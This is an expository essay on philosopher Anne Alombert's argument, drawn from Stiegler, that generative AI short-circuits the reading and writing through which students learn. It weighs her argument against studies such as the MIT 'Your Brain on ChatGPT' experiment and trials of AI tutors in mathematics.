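# Anne Alombert on generative AI, schooling and the transmission of knowledge

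## Before ChatGPT: Stiegler on memory, attention and school, and Alombert's work to 2022

Anne Alombert is a French philosopher of technology who argues that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT can take over the reading, writing and interpreting through which people make knowledge their own. She wrote her doctoral thesis on the philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Jacques Derrida and is a maîtresse de conférences (a permanent lecturer) at Université Paris 8. She contributed to *Bifurquer* (2020), a collective book that the philosopher Bernard Stiegler directed in the last year of his life, and later wrote a study of his thought, *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler* (2025). Her books on digital technology include *Schizophrénie numérique* (2023) and *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity", 2025). Between 2021 and 2025 she sat on the Conseil national du numérique, a council of about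 twenty researchers, entrepreneurs, lawyers and others that advised the French government on digital questions.

Most of Alombert's case is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The core of her case comes from Stiegler (1952–2020), who built his philosophy on the claim that human memory has never been stored in the brain alone.

### Memory and its supports

Stiegler called human memory "organological", meaning that remembering depends on the relation between the brain and artificial organs such as notebooks, books and recordings. Alombert still starts from this idea. In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Henri Verdier and Philippe Lemoine, she concludes that no purely human intelligence exists, because people have thought with the help of artefacts ever since the first cut flints.

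In *Votre attention, s'il vous plaît !* (2022), Alombert and Kokshagina explained the theory's technical vocabulary to a general public. Stiegler took "retention" and "protention" from Edmund Husserl's work on how consciousness experiences time. Primary retention is what a person holds on to while perceiving, such as the notes of a tune that have just sounded. Secondary retention is the memory that remains afterwards. Memories steer later perception, which is why, for Stiegler, two people never perceive the same thing in the same object. Memories also give rise to expectations, or protentions. Attention combines retentions and protentions. Because no two people share a past, no two attend in quite the same way. Alombert uses the word "singularity" for what is distinctive in how someone interprets and expresses things.

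Stiegler added tertiary retention, a trace that someone keeps outside the body, such as an entry in an appointment book, a diary, a letter, a painting, a film or a database. These traces can outlive the people who made them and so carry knowledge from one generation to the next.

A child who inherits geometry books still has to learn geometry. Putting knowledge into an object is exteriorization. Learning it from the object is interiorization, which requires the learner to recall what the object records, practise it, interpret it and eventually change it. *Pour un numérique au service des savoirs* (2021), a Conseil national du numérique report that Alombert co-wrote, quotes Stiegler on this process. He wrote that all knowledge begins with automatisms the brain acquires, and that the knower must then be able to use these automatisms to undo them, an ability people usually call autonomy or a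 critical mind. For example, a pupil who has practised spelling until it needs no thought can write sentences that were not in any drill.

The same object can support this work or replace it. Alombert and Kokshagina call the replacement a short circuit, meaning that people reach a result without the mental or social activity that used to lead to it. They give two everyday examples. People who write something down no longer need to remember it, and people whose phones complete their words no longer need to know the spelling rules or pay attention to the language they are using. The mechanism is the same for a shopping list and an essay, but nobody minds no longer having to memorise a shopping list. The theory therefore needs a further judgment about which activities are worth keeping for their own sake, and Stiegler and Alombert choose interpretation, reflection and invention.

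Stiegler called the lasting damage proletarianization. He took the word from Marx's analysis of the artisan whose skill passes into a machine, leaving a worker who merely tends it, and widened it to cover any loss of one's own knowledge to a system that now does the work. Even a well-paid professional can lose knowledge in this way. Stiegler distinguished knowing how to make things, knowing how to live and theoretical knowledge, and Alombert applied the same division to digital technology in *Interview Anne Alombert (CNNUM)* (2022). She said that digital tools spread through society before people had time to develop any of these kinds of knowledge about them. Because most citizens can operate the tools but very few understand how they work, what economic logic drives them or what they do to people, she argued for teaching the history of technology at school.

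### Plato and Kant on written memory

Alombert traces the problem back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, and credits Stiegler with showing her its importance. In it, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers a king the new art of writing as a *pharmakon* for memory. The king answers that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves. The Greek word can mean either remedy or poison, and Derrida emphasized this double meaning in his 1968 essay "La pharmacie de Platon". In *Panser les écrans et les esprits*, the written version of a 2023 talk, Alombert (2024) argues that writing is both. It is a remedy because it stores knowledge across generations. It becomes a poison when the people who pass on and receive that knowledge stop recalling, internalizing, interpreting and transforming it. Politically, she adds, citizens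 can use writing for argued debate, and sophists can use it to manipulate minds.

This is a generous reading of Plato. The king in the story is much harsher on writing than Alombert is, and Socrates later prefers live conversation to any book. The list of things a good reader must do comes from the modern theory. But the dialogue does provide an early and very clear statement of the worry, and a word that lets her refuse to choose between being for or against a technology.

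Her second source is Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?" Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and one of his examples is relying on a book instead of one's own understanding. Alombert pairs this with his confidence in the printed word. She writes that books spread knowledge in public but can also replace thinking if readers repeat what they have read without reflecting on it or criticising it. She had already applied Kant's question to digital technology in a 2017 article.

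She says that Kant's point is the same as Plato's. Kant and Stiegler differ, though, on the causes of immaturity. Kant blamed it largely on laziness and cowardice, and advised people to have the courage to think. Stiegler and Alombert put much more of the blame on how a medium works and who profits from it, which makes courage less of a remedy.

Stiegler explained why by comparing books with film. A reader has to turn the pages and, with more effort, imagine the sounds and images that the text leaves out. A film supplies those sounds and images and sets the pace, so the viewer's stream of consciousness follows the film's. Stiegler called films and broadcasts "industrial temporal objects", and Alombert and Kokshagina use the idea to explain why people sit through television programmes that do not interest them. Broadcasters learned to sell this effect. In 2004 Patrick Le Lay, head of the French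 channel TF1, described his business as selling "available human brain time" to Coca-Cola.

### School, and the dispute over deep attention

Stiegler's central argument in *Prendre soin de la jeunesse et des générations* (2008; published in English in 2010 as *Taking Care of Youth and the Generations*) is that companies that sell children's attention compete with their teachers. He regarded attention as learned rather than innate. In *Making a Mouk*, Stiegler (2016) wrote that it forms between the generations, first of all through the attention that older people pay to younger ones. This begins at home. School then trains the pupil's attention on written texts, for hours at a time and over many years, until the pupil can follow a long argument and answer it.

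That gives school a larger task than passing on information. Stiegler saw the compulsory schooling that France introduced in the nineteenth century as an attempt to bring everyone to the intellectual maturity that Kant had described. He called schools "programme institutions" and contrasted them with the "programme industries" of broadcasting and marketing, which compete with schools for children's time. According to the abstract of the English edition, Stiegler (2010) held that these industries reverse the relationship between adults and children when they make the young a target audience. Gratton, in a review of *Taking Care of Youth and the Generations*, writes that Stiegler expected this to produce people who cannot attend to themselves or to others, and therefore cannot take responsibility for their fellow citizens.

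This argument is philosophical and historical, and Stiegler also needed some evidence that young people's attention had changed. He found support in *Hyper and Deep Attention* (2007), in which the American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles contrasted two cognitive styles. Deep attention means concentrating on a single object, such as a novel, for a long time and ignoring one's surroundings. Hyper attention means switching quickly between tasks, preferring several streams of information at once, wanting a high level of stimulation and getting bored easily. Hayles thought that a generational shift from deep to hyper attention was under way, and that it was stronger in younger groups.

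She presented this as a hypothesis and partly as a forecast, since she expected the full effects only when children who were then twelve reached university. When Stiegler took up the term, he also cited figures from the Kaiser Family Foundation, a US health-policy organisation. His *Biopower, psychopower and the logic of the scapegoat* says that media capture Americans' attention for six hours a day, and that the foundation's estimate for adolescents rises to eight and a half hours once it allows for the use of several media together. These figures measure time spent with media and don't show whether teenagers have become less able to read a long book.

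Hayles later spoke with more confidence. In the Conseil national du numérique's interview *From deep attention to hyper attention*, she said that a good deal of research in cognitive science and neuroscience indicates the shift. The council's authors wrote more cautiously in 2021 that the debates on the cognitive effects of digital media remained unsettled.

Stiegler also used the distinction for a different purpose. Hayles described a generational difference that universities should prepare for, and in the council's summary of her work, digital media weaken focused attention but strengthen the ability to handle several tasks at once. Stiegler treated hyper attention as a symptom of "psychopower", the industrial capture of minds, and in his account few gains offset the loss. Alombert follows him. In her 2023 talk, she says that hyper attention often goes with an inability to focus, a constant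 need for stimulation and various forms of hyperactivity. She also says that Hayles's work has shown that the change of media has psychic effects, which is a much firmer claim than Hayles's 2007 hypothesis. Writing with Kokshagina in 2022, Alombert had reported the same claim in the conditional.

### The council's reports of 2021 and 2022

Alombert wrote the 2021 report on knowledge with three other members of the council, Justine Cassell, Olga Kokshagina and Serge Tisseron, after a year in which the pandemic had moved much teaching online. Their main proposition was that people build knowledge together rather than consume it. Access to information is therefore not enough. Someone has to sort and classify it, and then a group of peers with shared norms has to criticise, interpret and transform it. Alombert and her co-writers worried that search engines and social networks were taking over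 the sorting by methods users could not inspect, and that automated calculation might also replace interpretation and debate.

They saw benefits in digital media. They noted that online videos had made some people who had broken with school want to learn again, and that Daphné Bavelier's research had found that certain video games developed players' visual and cognitive skills. They liked tools that let readers annotate a text and argue about it, and they praised Wikipedia, while admitting that only a tiny share of people contribute to it. The Conseil national du numérique nevertheless insisted on the written word. They noted that schools and universities still certify people largely through writing, and cited Laura Robinson's finding that graduate parents widen the gap with families that lack books by giving their children both books and digital tools. They concluded that reading critically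 and writing were more necessary than ever, because a video cannot always convey a complex thought.

The 2022 report, which Alombert led with Kokshagina, is about the attention economy, the business of turning people's time and attention into something to sell. It starts from a double meaning in French, where paying attention means being both *attentif* (concentrated) and *attentionné* (considerate of others). Children learn the two together through joint attention, as when an adult and a child look at the same thing and each knows that the other is looking. A class following a lesson shares attention in a similar way, and Alombert and Kokshagina thought distance teaching made it harder to concentrate partly because it weakened this sharing.

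The research they reviewed gave Stiegler mixed support. Several studies associated multitasking on screens with distractibility and weaker sustained attention, but another found no notable harm, and in one more, people who multitasked did better on a different cognitive measure. On memory, they relied on a well-known 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. Bavelier's summary for the council was that using digital technology weakens memory for content and strengthens memory for where to find it. That fits the idea of a short circuit quite well. However, other research suggested that people who store information on a device may concentrate better on things that matter more to them, and remember those for longer. If that is right, relying on a device to remember can free people's attention as well as weaken their memory. Alombert and Kokshagina accepted this, on condition that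 notifications do not keep interrupting them.

This is one reason they refused to condemn screens as such. They wrote that researchers studying the effects on health had trouble telling causes from correlations. The effect of screens on small children's development also shrank once researchers accounted for a lack of toys, leisure activities and adults available to interact with the child. They distinguished watching television passively from hearing a parent tell a story with a tablet, and cited studies finding that children transfer what they learn better when the medium is interactive and an adult takes part.

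Their other reason was that they blamed the platforms' business model. They argued that digital technologies could have served as new supports for memory and reflection, but that platforms funded by advertising had built them to hold users for as long as possible. A ban, they said, would leave that business model alone and restrict people's liberties, and they gave China's limits on video games as the example to avoid. They had no more faith in gadgets sold to restore concentration, such as headsets that measure it. Their position applies the idea of the *pharmakon* to policy, since it holds that the same object may do people good if the conditions under which they use it change.

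One passage of the report, about software that completes a search query while the user is still typing, comes close to what Alombert would soon write about ChatGPT. Alombert and Kokshagina argued that such software, while seeming to guess what people are looking for, leads them to look for something else, an average query calculated from everyone else's past searches. They said this cuts short people's attempts to put their own questions into words. They feared for research in particular, because it depends on hesitation, error and odd questions. They supported this argument with Stiegler's reasoning about protentions but offered no experiment.

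## From 2023: her argument that automated writing weakens learning

Alombert began writing about ChatGPT within months of its release. Her publication list at Université Paris 8 includes four articles from April 2023 alone. One is "Comment penser ChatGPT ?" ("How should we think about ChatGPT?"), written for the Conseil national du numérique. She warned of "the dangers of computational automata" in the title of another, for the magazine *Le Vent se lève*, and asked in the title of a third whether ChatGPT was artificial intelligence or artificial stupidity. That year she also published *Schizophrénie numérique*, subtitled "The crisis of the mind in the age of new technologies". In 2025 she published "Courts-circuits algorithmiques" ("Algorithmic short circuits") in the journal *Esprit*, and then *De la bêtise artificielle*.

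### The argument in five steps

Two articles of 2025 set out her reasoning at length. In February Alombert, in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, compared automated writing with the spread of the alphabet. In July Alombert (2025), in *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »*, described a "proletarianization of expression", in which people hand their ability to write or speak over to a machine. The argument runs as follows:

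1. Writing forms thought, because it makes people use their memory and imagination.
2. A chatbot delivers a finished text without the writer having to interpret anything.
3. Capacities that people stop exercising weaken.
4. People whose capacities have weakened come to depend on the system.
5. They then have less knowledge of their own to pass on, and the culture stops renewing itself.

Alombert bases her idea that writing forms thought on the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and the anthropologist Jack Goody, who held that language and writing don't just carry ready-made messages but change how people think. She adds that writers draw on memory, because they start from what they have lived through, and on imagination, because they have to picture someone to address. Both differ from person to person, so what people write shows their singularity. Her argument is more convincing for an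 essay than for a form letter, where the writer has little to work out. People also form thoughts in conversation, but schools rely heavily on writing.

A chatbot calculates which signs probably answer a request, so it can produce a text without anyone interpreting a fact, checking a claim or weighing one view against another. In the conversation that Alombert and colleagues published in June 2026, she imagined this process with no person involved, where one AI writes a prompt, a second turns it into a text, and that text becomes the prompt for a third. Students rarely go that far, and how much of that work they skip depends on what they ask for. When Verdier remarked that many French students load their course into a model and have it coach them for exams, Alombert agreed that teachers should encourage such active uses. Her argument is limited to having a machine compose text.

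Alombert's claim that unused capacities weaken needs evidence more than her other claims do. She cites Maryanne Wolf, an American reading researcher, for the view that the move from print to screens changes the connections that form in the brain. She also cites the essay-writing study in which MIT researchers wrote of "cognitive debt", but concedes that the study may not be representative.

The word "proletarianization" also blurs the difference between losing a skill and never acquiring it. Marx's artisan lost a skill, whereas a fourteen-year-old who has never built an argument may never learn how. Alombert's remarks on basic knowledge fit the fourteen-year-old better. She says that people should count on their fingers and write out multiplications before they use a calculator, and should learn to write with a pencil and formulate arguments before they write prompts. If she is right, the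 same chatbot is riskier for a beginner than for someone who already writes well.

Alombert draws on Kant to discuss dependence on AI. In July 2025 the French government launched a plan to spread AI among businesses under the slogan "Osez l'IA !" ("Dare to use AI!"), which she compared with Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, "Dare to know!" Kant had mocked people who need not think as long as they can pay, and she rewrote the line so that they pay for a ChatGPT subscription. Dependence alone doesn't prove harm, since literate people depend on writing and few would give it up. Alombert worries that people would be giving up an ability they need to think on their own, and that a private company would control the replacement. She told Lemoine that free versions may not stay free and that not everyone can pay for the best one.

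Alombert's last step is to extend the argument from the individual to the culture. On her reading of Plato, knowledge stops developing once people merely repeat what is stored, so a generation could have more books than any before it and still transmit less knowledge. She offers no measure of this, and it would probably take decades to observe.

### An illustration: an essay on Kant, written alone and by prompt

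Suppose a student has to answer the question "Did Kant think that books help people to think for themselves?" using his 1784 essay. Working alone, she notices that Kant lists a book among the things people use in place of their own understanding. Later, he places his hopes in scholars who address a reading public in print. The two passages seem to clash. She first thinks Kant contradicted himself, but rejects that idea after rereading the text. She remembers copying from a revision guide, and tries distinguishing between obeying a book and arguing with it. Then she imagines her teacher objecting that Kant also told people to obey, and she goes back to the text to see whether that matters.

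Now suppose that she types the question into a chatbot. It returns a competent essay that makes the same distinction, and she changes a few words and hands it in. The steps that have disappeared are:

- reading Kant's own words and noticing that two passages clash;
- recalling something from her own life that bears on the problem;
- trying out a thesis and giving it up;
- picturing a reader who objects, and answering that reader;
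- choosing the order of the argument and the words.

The student still has to ask for the essay, read it and decide whether it is good enough, though she can hardly judge an essay on Kant without having read him. The second essay may well earn the higher mark. If she had written a draft first and then asked the chatbot for objections, she would have skipped only part of one step.

Samira Ouardi (2026), in *Habiter le tiers sociotechnique*, makes a similar point without Stiegler's vocabulary. She argues that the danger of language models lies less in their mistakes than in the loss of the detours, slowness and dead ends through which people learn. The abandoned thesis about Kant contradicting himself is one such dead end. It leaves no trace in the finished essay, so a teacher who marks only the essay can't tell whether the student pursued it.

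### Why this differs from the old fear of writing

Most people would now say that Plato's king was wrong to think writing would do more harm than good, and a critic may expect the fear of chatbots to fade in the same way. The French education scholar Philippe Meirieu suggests in *L’École et l’éducation face à l’intelligence artificielle* that generative AI can count as a new stage in the externalization of memory, after writing, books, libraries, audiovisual media and the internet.

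Alombert replies that people who relied on written texts handed over the storage of knowledge, while people who ask ChatGPT for a text also hand over expression. A student who reads a book on Kant still has to write the essay. She doesn't present this as a complete break, and told Lemoine that she distrusts talk of absolute novelty because it makes innovations harder to understand. The alphabet, the typewriter and the word processor all automated something. But she sees a leap in the fact that a machine can now produce apparently meaningful texts without anyone interpreting anything.

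The difference is real, but it isn't quite as new as she suggests. Athenians who had to plead in court could buy a speech from a professional writer such as Lysias, and in the *Phaedrus* itself, Phaedrus carries a speech by Lysias that he has been trying to learn. Alombert herself describes sophists reciting speeches that they had neither written nor understood. The biggest change is the price, which now lets nearly all pupils have a ghostwriter for every exercise, when few ever had one before.

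Lemoine credits her with identifying two further differences, the speed of the change and the power of the companies behind it. He notes that nearly three thousand years separate the invention of writing from Socrates's questions about it. The gap is only a few centuries if measured from the Greek alphabet, but even that gave teachers far longer to adapt than they have had since 2022.

A defender of AI could accept all this and still find the exchange worthwhile, since readers probably lost some of the memory that oral poets had but gained libraries. To resist the comparison, Alombert has to hold that composing matters more to thinking than memorizing does. The Kant example partly supports this claim, because most of what the student skipped was reasoning.

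### Artificial stupidity

Citéphilo's *La bêtise artificielle* (2025), the announcement of a talk by Alombert, opens by stating that artificial intelligence does not exist and that artificial stupidity marks our time. In the 2026 conversation, she said this was not an insult to machines. To her, asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent makes no more sense than asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. In her view, AI systems may destroy some of people's mental capacities and, above all, fill the world with insipid, meaningless content. She uses *bêtise* for this collective loss of meaning, which she distinguishes from any individual's lack of intelligence.

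The epigraph of *De la bêtise artificielle* comes from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who wrote that texts and images invade us and that stupidity is never silent or blind. Alombert said that from 2022 onwards she worried that people could generate so much material that it would drown whatever was relevant or singular. She now sees this in "AI slop", the mass of poor generated content on music platforms and in scientific publishing. As one example, she cites an article in *The Atlantic* about a 2026 machine-learning conference that received so many submissions, many of them generated, that the organisers used AI to review them. Some researchers received reviews quoting passages that weren't in their papers.

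The first danger for learners is that they will not find good sources, or will find invented references instead of real ones. Alombert adds a second, the loss of trust. A fake text deceives only readers who are willing to believe it, but if readers learn that they can never tell a generated text from one that somebody has checked, they may stop believing either, and a pupil who trusts no source can't learn much from any. Schools are partly protected because teachers, librarians and publishers choose much of what pupils read. The danger is greater when pupils search the open web by themselves.

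She also fears that generated text will spoil the data companies use to train later models. She cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who showed in *Nature* that models degrade when developers train them indiscriminately on the output of earlier models, losing rare cases first. However, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided this collapse when generated data was added to the original human data instead of replacing it. Her conclusion that the culture will run dry therefore depends on whether people go on writing and whether developers keep what they write.

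### Lemoine's question, and the business model

Lemoine found the beginning of her book more balanced than its title. He asked why she treated AI as a poison from the outset if it is a *pharmakon*, which can be either remedy or poison. Alombert gave him two reasons. The first was tactical, because she wanted to counter companies that already present AI as a remedy for everything, including loneliness and a shortage of teachers. The second was that generative AI, as the technology giants now deploy it, rests on an economic model she considers inherently toxic. She thinks the companies' pursuit of profit has made the technology a poison.

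Several of her complaints concern the companies' business practices. She argues that companies have their chatbots say "I" and agree with users because people who grow attached to a product keep using it. She calls this an economy of attachment and sees it as the successor to the attention economy of social networks. She also objects that companies take authors' work without paying for it. Other complaints would apply whoever owned the system. A language model calculates probable sequences, can produce plausible falsehoods, and gives students essays on request.

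The student with the Kant assignment could still skip the same five steps using a free chatbot run by a public university, even if it carried no advertising and never said "I". Alombert's February 2025 claim that the risks came less from digital technologies than from their appropriation by near-monopolies doesn't account for this case.

She came closer to it in the 2026 conversation. When Lemoine asked whether AI could exist in a different way, she said yes, but she meant other algorithmic technologies, not generative AI as people know it. She insisted that what a tool does matters as well as how people use it. Automatic transcription, for example, can help researchers search video recordings by keyword while leaving the interpretation to them. On this view, a tool that writes the essay is bad for a learner whoever owns it, and the business model adds to the harm by pushing people to use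 it more.

### Does prediction produce the average?

Alombert also argues that a system built on prediction produces probable, average text. In *Assurer nos libertés à l’ère de l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), which presented a note by Alombert, the Conseil national du numérique warned that generative AI might make content more uniform and hide anything new. A year later Alombert made the stronger claim that algorithms eliminate every singularity and novelty, because original expressions are too rare in the data to count. Lemoine quotes a line from *De la bêtise artificielle* in which Alombert calls the elimination of such singularities the real danger, as opposed to the "technological singularity" of runaway AI.

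He also asked her how predicting the next word differs from forecasting a storm. She answered that a weather forecast doesn't produce the storm, whereas software that predicts language also produces it, and people then accept what the software suggests. Her reply combines the claim that people who write with these systems come to write alike with the claim that the systems can't produce anything new. The two claims need separate tests.

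Research supports the claim about people fairly well. Alombert mentions studies suggesting that scientists who use ChatGPT to help write articles adopt words typical of its output. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some short-story writers access to AI-generated ideas. Readers judged the stories written with these ideas more creative and better written, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories resembled one another more. This loss of variety is close to what Alombert fears.

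Padmakumar and He complicate her explanation in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). They had people write argumentative essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT or with no model. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, while InstructGPT was a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3, so in this experiment the uniformity came with the tuning and not from prediction alone. Because companies choose to tune their models, the result fits her complaints about the industry better than her account of the technology.

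The claim about the systems is much weaker. A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it, and chatbots usually draw at random from the likelier options instead of always taking the top one. If a model had two equally likely ways to continue at each of 300 words, it could write 2<sup>300</sup> different texts, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Almost all of them would be new strings of words, although they might all express the same idea. Developers also train models to solve problems by rewarding correct answers, which can favour a rare solution that works over a common one that fails.

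Raphaël Doan (2026), in *Et l’IA créa*, disputes the view that AI is merely "frozen knowledge", citing mathematical problems that models have solved. Mathematics is a fair test, because Alombert herself gives a new theorem as an example of the singular event that changes a field's direction. She defines a true invention as an original interpretation of the past that departs from majority opinion.

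By that standard, AI produced real novelties in the autumn of 2026. Computer scientists had long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found with no human input. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, as Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

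These results refute the strong form of her premise. In June 2026 she also remarked, provocatively by her own account, that generative AI isn't really innovative because people could already write novels and recipes without it. The results make that remark outdated too, because nobody had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis before. She could still argue that most generated text is conventional, which may well be true of school essays, and that nothing can reward originality in an essay on Kant the way a proof checker can in mathematics.

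Her argument about learning doesn't depend on the premise. A student who hands in a machine-written essay skips the same steps whether the essay is brilliant or dull, and better results make skipping them more tempting. Mathematicians responded to the new proofs in a way that is closer to what she wants from learners. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They worked through a machine-produced result and changed it, which is what Alombert means by interiorization. They could do this because they had already spent years proving things for themselves.

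## 2025 and 2026: what studies of students using AI found

Alombert's evidence that people lose abilities when they hand their writing to a chatbot comes mainly from one small experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 adults, most of them students at universities around Boston, while they wrote short essays. Other researchers have since tested how using AI affects students' learning. Their experiments are mostly larger, but few involve writing.

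### The MIT essay experiment

Kosmyna and her co-authors randomly assigned 18 people to each of three groups. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use any website except AI chatbots, and the third had no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay answering a question from the SAT, an American university entrance test, such as "Is having too many choices a problem?" They wore headsets with 32 electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical signals through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Afterwards an interviewer asked them, among other things, to quote a sentence from their essay without looking at it.

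In the first session none of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted a sentence correctly, while 15 of the search-engine users and 16 of the unaided writers did. The gap narrowed once people knew the question was coming. 14 ChatGPT users could quote correctly in the second session and 12 in the third, compared with 16 in each of the other groups both times. So most ChatGPT users could remember a sentence when they had a reason to, and they had probably paid little attention to the text in the first session.

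The researchers used the EEG signals to estimate connectivity, or how strongly activity at each electrode influenced activity at the others. They reported that it was strongest in people writing without tools and weakest in people using ChatGPT. In the theta band, a range of slow waves that they link to working memory, they counted 65 significant connections for the unaided writers and 29 for the ChatGPT users. They concluded that ChatGPT users had less to hold in mind, as one would expect if ChatGPT was supplying the sentences.

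The phrase "cognitive debt" depends on a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. Nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools, and nine former unaided writers used ChatGPT. All of them chose from topics they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than the unaided writers had in their second and third sessions, but stronger connectivity than in their first. Missed practice explains the weaker connectivity at least as well as a lost ability does, because the unaided writers had practised writing without tools three times in the laboratory and the former ChatGPT users hadn't practised it there at all.

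The paper reports this session's recall results in contradictory ways. In the interview results, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users now writing alone quoted correctly, but only one of the nine former unaided writers now using ChatGPT did. That would mean recall depended on how people wrote that day, and that three earlier sessions with ChatGPT had not visibly harmed it. In their abstract, however, Kosmyna and colleagues write that the people who had just switched to ChatGPT had the higher recall, which would suggest that earlier habits last. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out this contradiction in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. The session's results on topic recognition support Alombert more clearly. All nine former unaided writers recognised all three of their earlier topics, but only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did.

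### What Alombert says the experiment showed

Alombert told Lemoine that, according to the MIT researchers, some areas of the brain are no longer used when people write with ChatGPT. She added that people who have grown used to ChatGPT find it much harder to write by themselves than people who have kept exercising their minds.

The first statement goes beyond the data. A weaker link between two electrodes doesn't mean that the brain areas beneath them are inactive, and Kosmyna and colleagues describe ChatGPT users' frontal regions as still active while the users checked the machine's suggestions and fitted them into their essays. The essays give little support to the second statement. Teachers gave high scores to those that former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, and everyone in the fourth session preferred their new essay to their previous one. But the former ChatGPT users did reuse phrases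 from their ChatGPT sessions, which is closer to the loss of singularity that Alombert fears than anything in the EEG results.

Her own reservation, that the study may not be representative, is fair but too mild, because the experiment would have other problems even with a representative sample. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also note that the MIT team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how it chose the pairs or making clear how it corrected for false positives. By their count, the ChatGPT users had more significant connections than the unaided writers in the beta band, a range of faster brain waves. They add that the 20-minute limit may have led people to rely on ChatGPT more than they otherwise would.

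One of their criticisms helps Alombert's case. They observe that people using a search engine quoted from their essays as well as people using no tool, which counts against the view that relying on any outside tool builds up a debt. Alombert doesn't hold that view. She distinguishes handing over the storage of knowledge from handing over expression, and the search-engine users had looked things up but still composed their own sentences. This result from the first session fits her distinction well, although quoting one sentence is a weak test of memory.

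### Wolf's claim about screens

Alombert presents the MIT study as confirming Wolf's view that the move from print to screens changes the brain. In the 2026 conversation, she contrasts handwriting and paper with typing and screens, and adds that some areas of the brain may fall into disuse and become hard to use again. The MIT experiment can't confirm Wolf's view, because all three groups typed their essays on a computer, including the people with the strongest connectivity.

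Neuroscientists broadly agree that learning to read changes the brain. Most comparisons of paper and screens measure comprehension rather than whether learning to read on a screen changes the brain differently. *Don't throw away your printed books* (Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies with more than 170,000 participants. Readers understood texts slightly better on paper, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). The advantage was larger when readers were short of time, and it disappeared when the texts were purely narrative. It also grew between 2000 and 2017, even though people were getting used to screens.

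Altamura, Vargas and Salmerón (2023), in *Do New Forms of Reading Pay Off?*, looked at people who read on screens in their free time. Younger pupils who did this more tended to understand texts slightly less well, while among older students the relationship was slightly positive. These are correlations, and weak readers may choose different things to read. Still, the pattern fits Alombert's view that beginners should learn with older tools first. Together the two analyses support a modest preference for paper, especially when a pupil is studying an informational text, but they don't show that screens leave parts of the brain unused.

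### Experiments that tested learning without AI

The best evidence for Alombert's worry about skipped practice comes from mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students worked on practice problems. Some used a plain chatbot that worked like ChatGPT, others used a tutor built on the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions designed to protect learning, and a comparison group had no AI. According to PsyPost's news report, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place over four 90-minute sessions at a large Turkish school in autumn 2023.

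Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. The researchers then tested everyone without AI. Students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards largely removed this harm, but the guarded tutor's advantage in practice didn't carry over into the test. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have misjudged both groups. Bastani and colleagues say students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". These students had most likely failed to learn something new, since four sessions are too few to wear away an established skill.

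Two larger or longer trials of AI tutors, both reported in 2026, found average gains of very different sizes. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covered 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had done. Scores in these classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

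Google and Fab AI equate that to more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. Students who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit grew by about 0.2 standard deviations for every standard deviation of prior skill, so if the relationship is linear, students well below the average gained almost nothing.

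The Tennessee trial produced a much smaller gain. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools over two school years. Within each school, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, and its AI tutor Khanmigo in remedial maths sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, with no clear differences between kinds of pupil. Earlier research suggests that the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI would have raised scores about as much.

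### Why the results differ

The effect of AI on learning depends largely on whether students do the thinking. In Sierra Leone, students were mainly trying to get an answer in only 5% of conversations. About 2% of Gemini's messages contained a direct solution, and about three-quarters contained guiding questions. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot could get complete solutions at any time.

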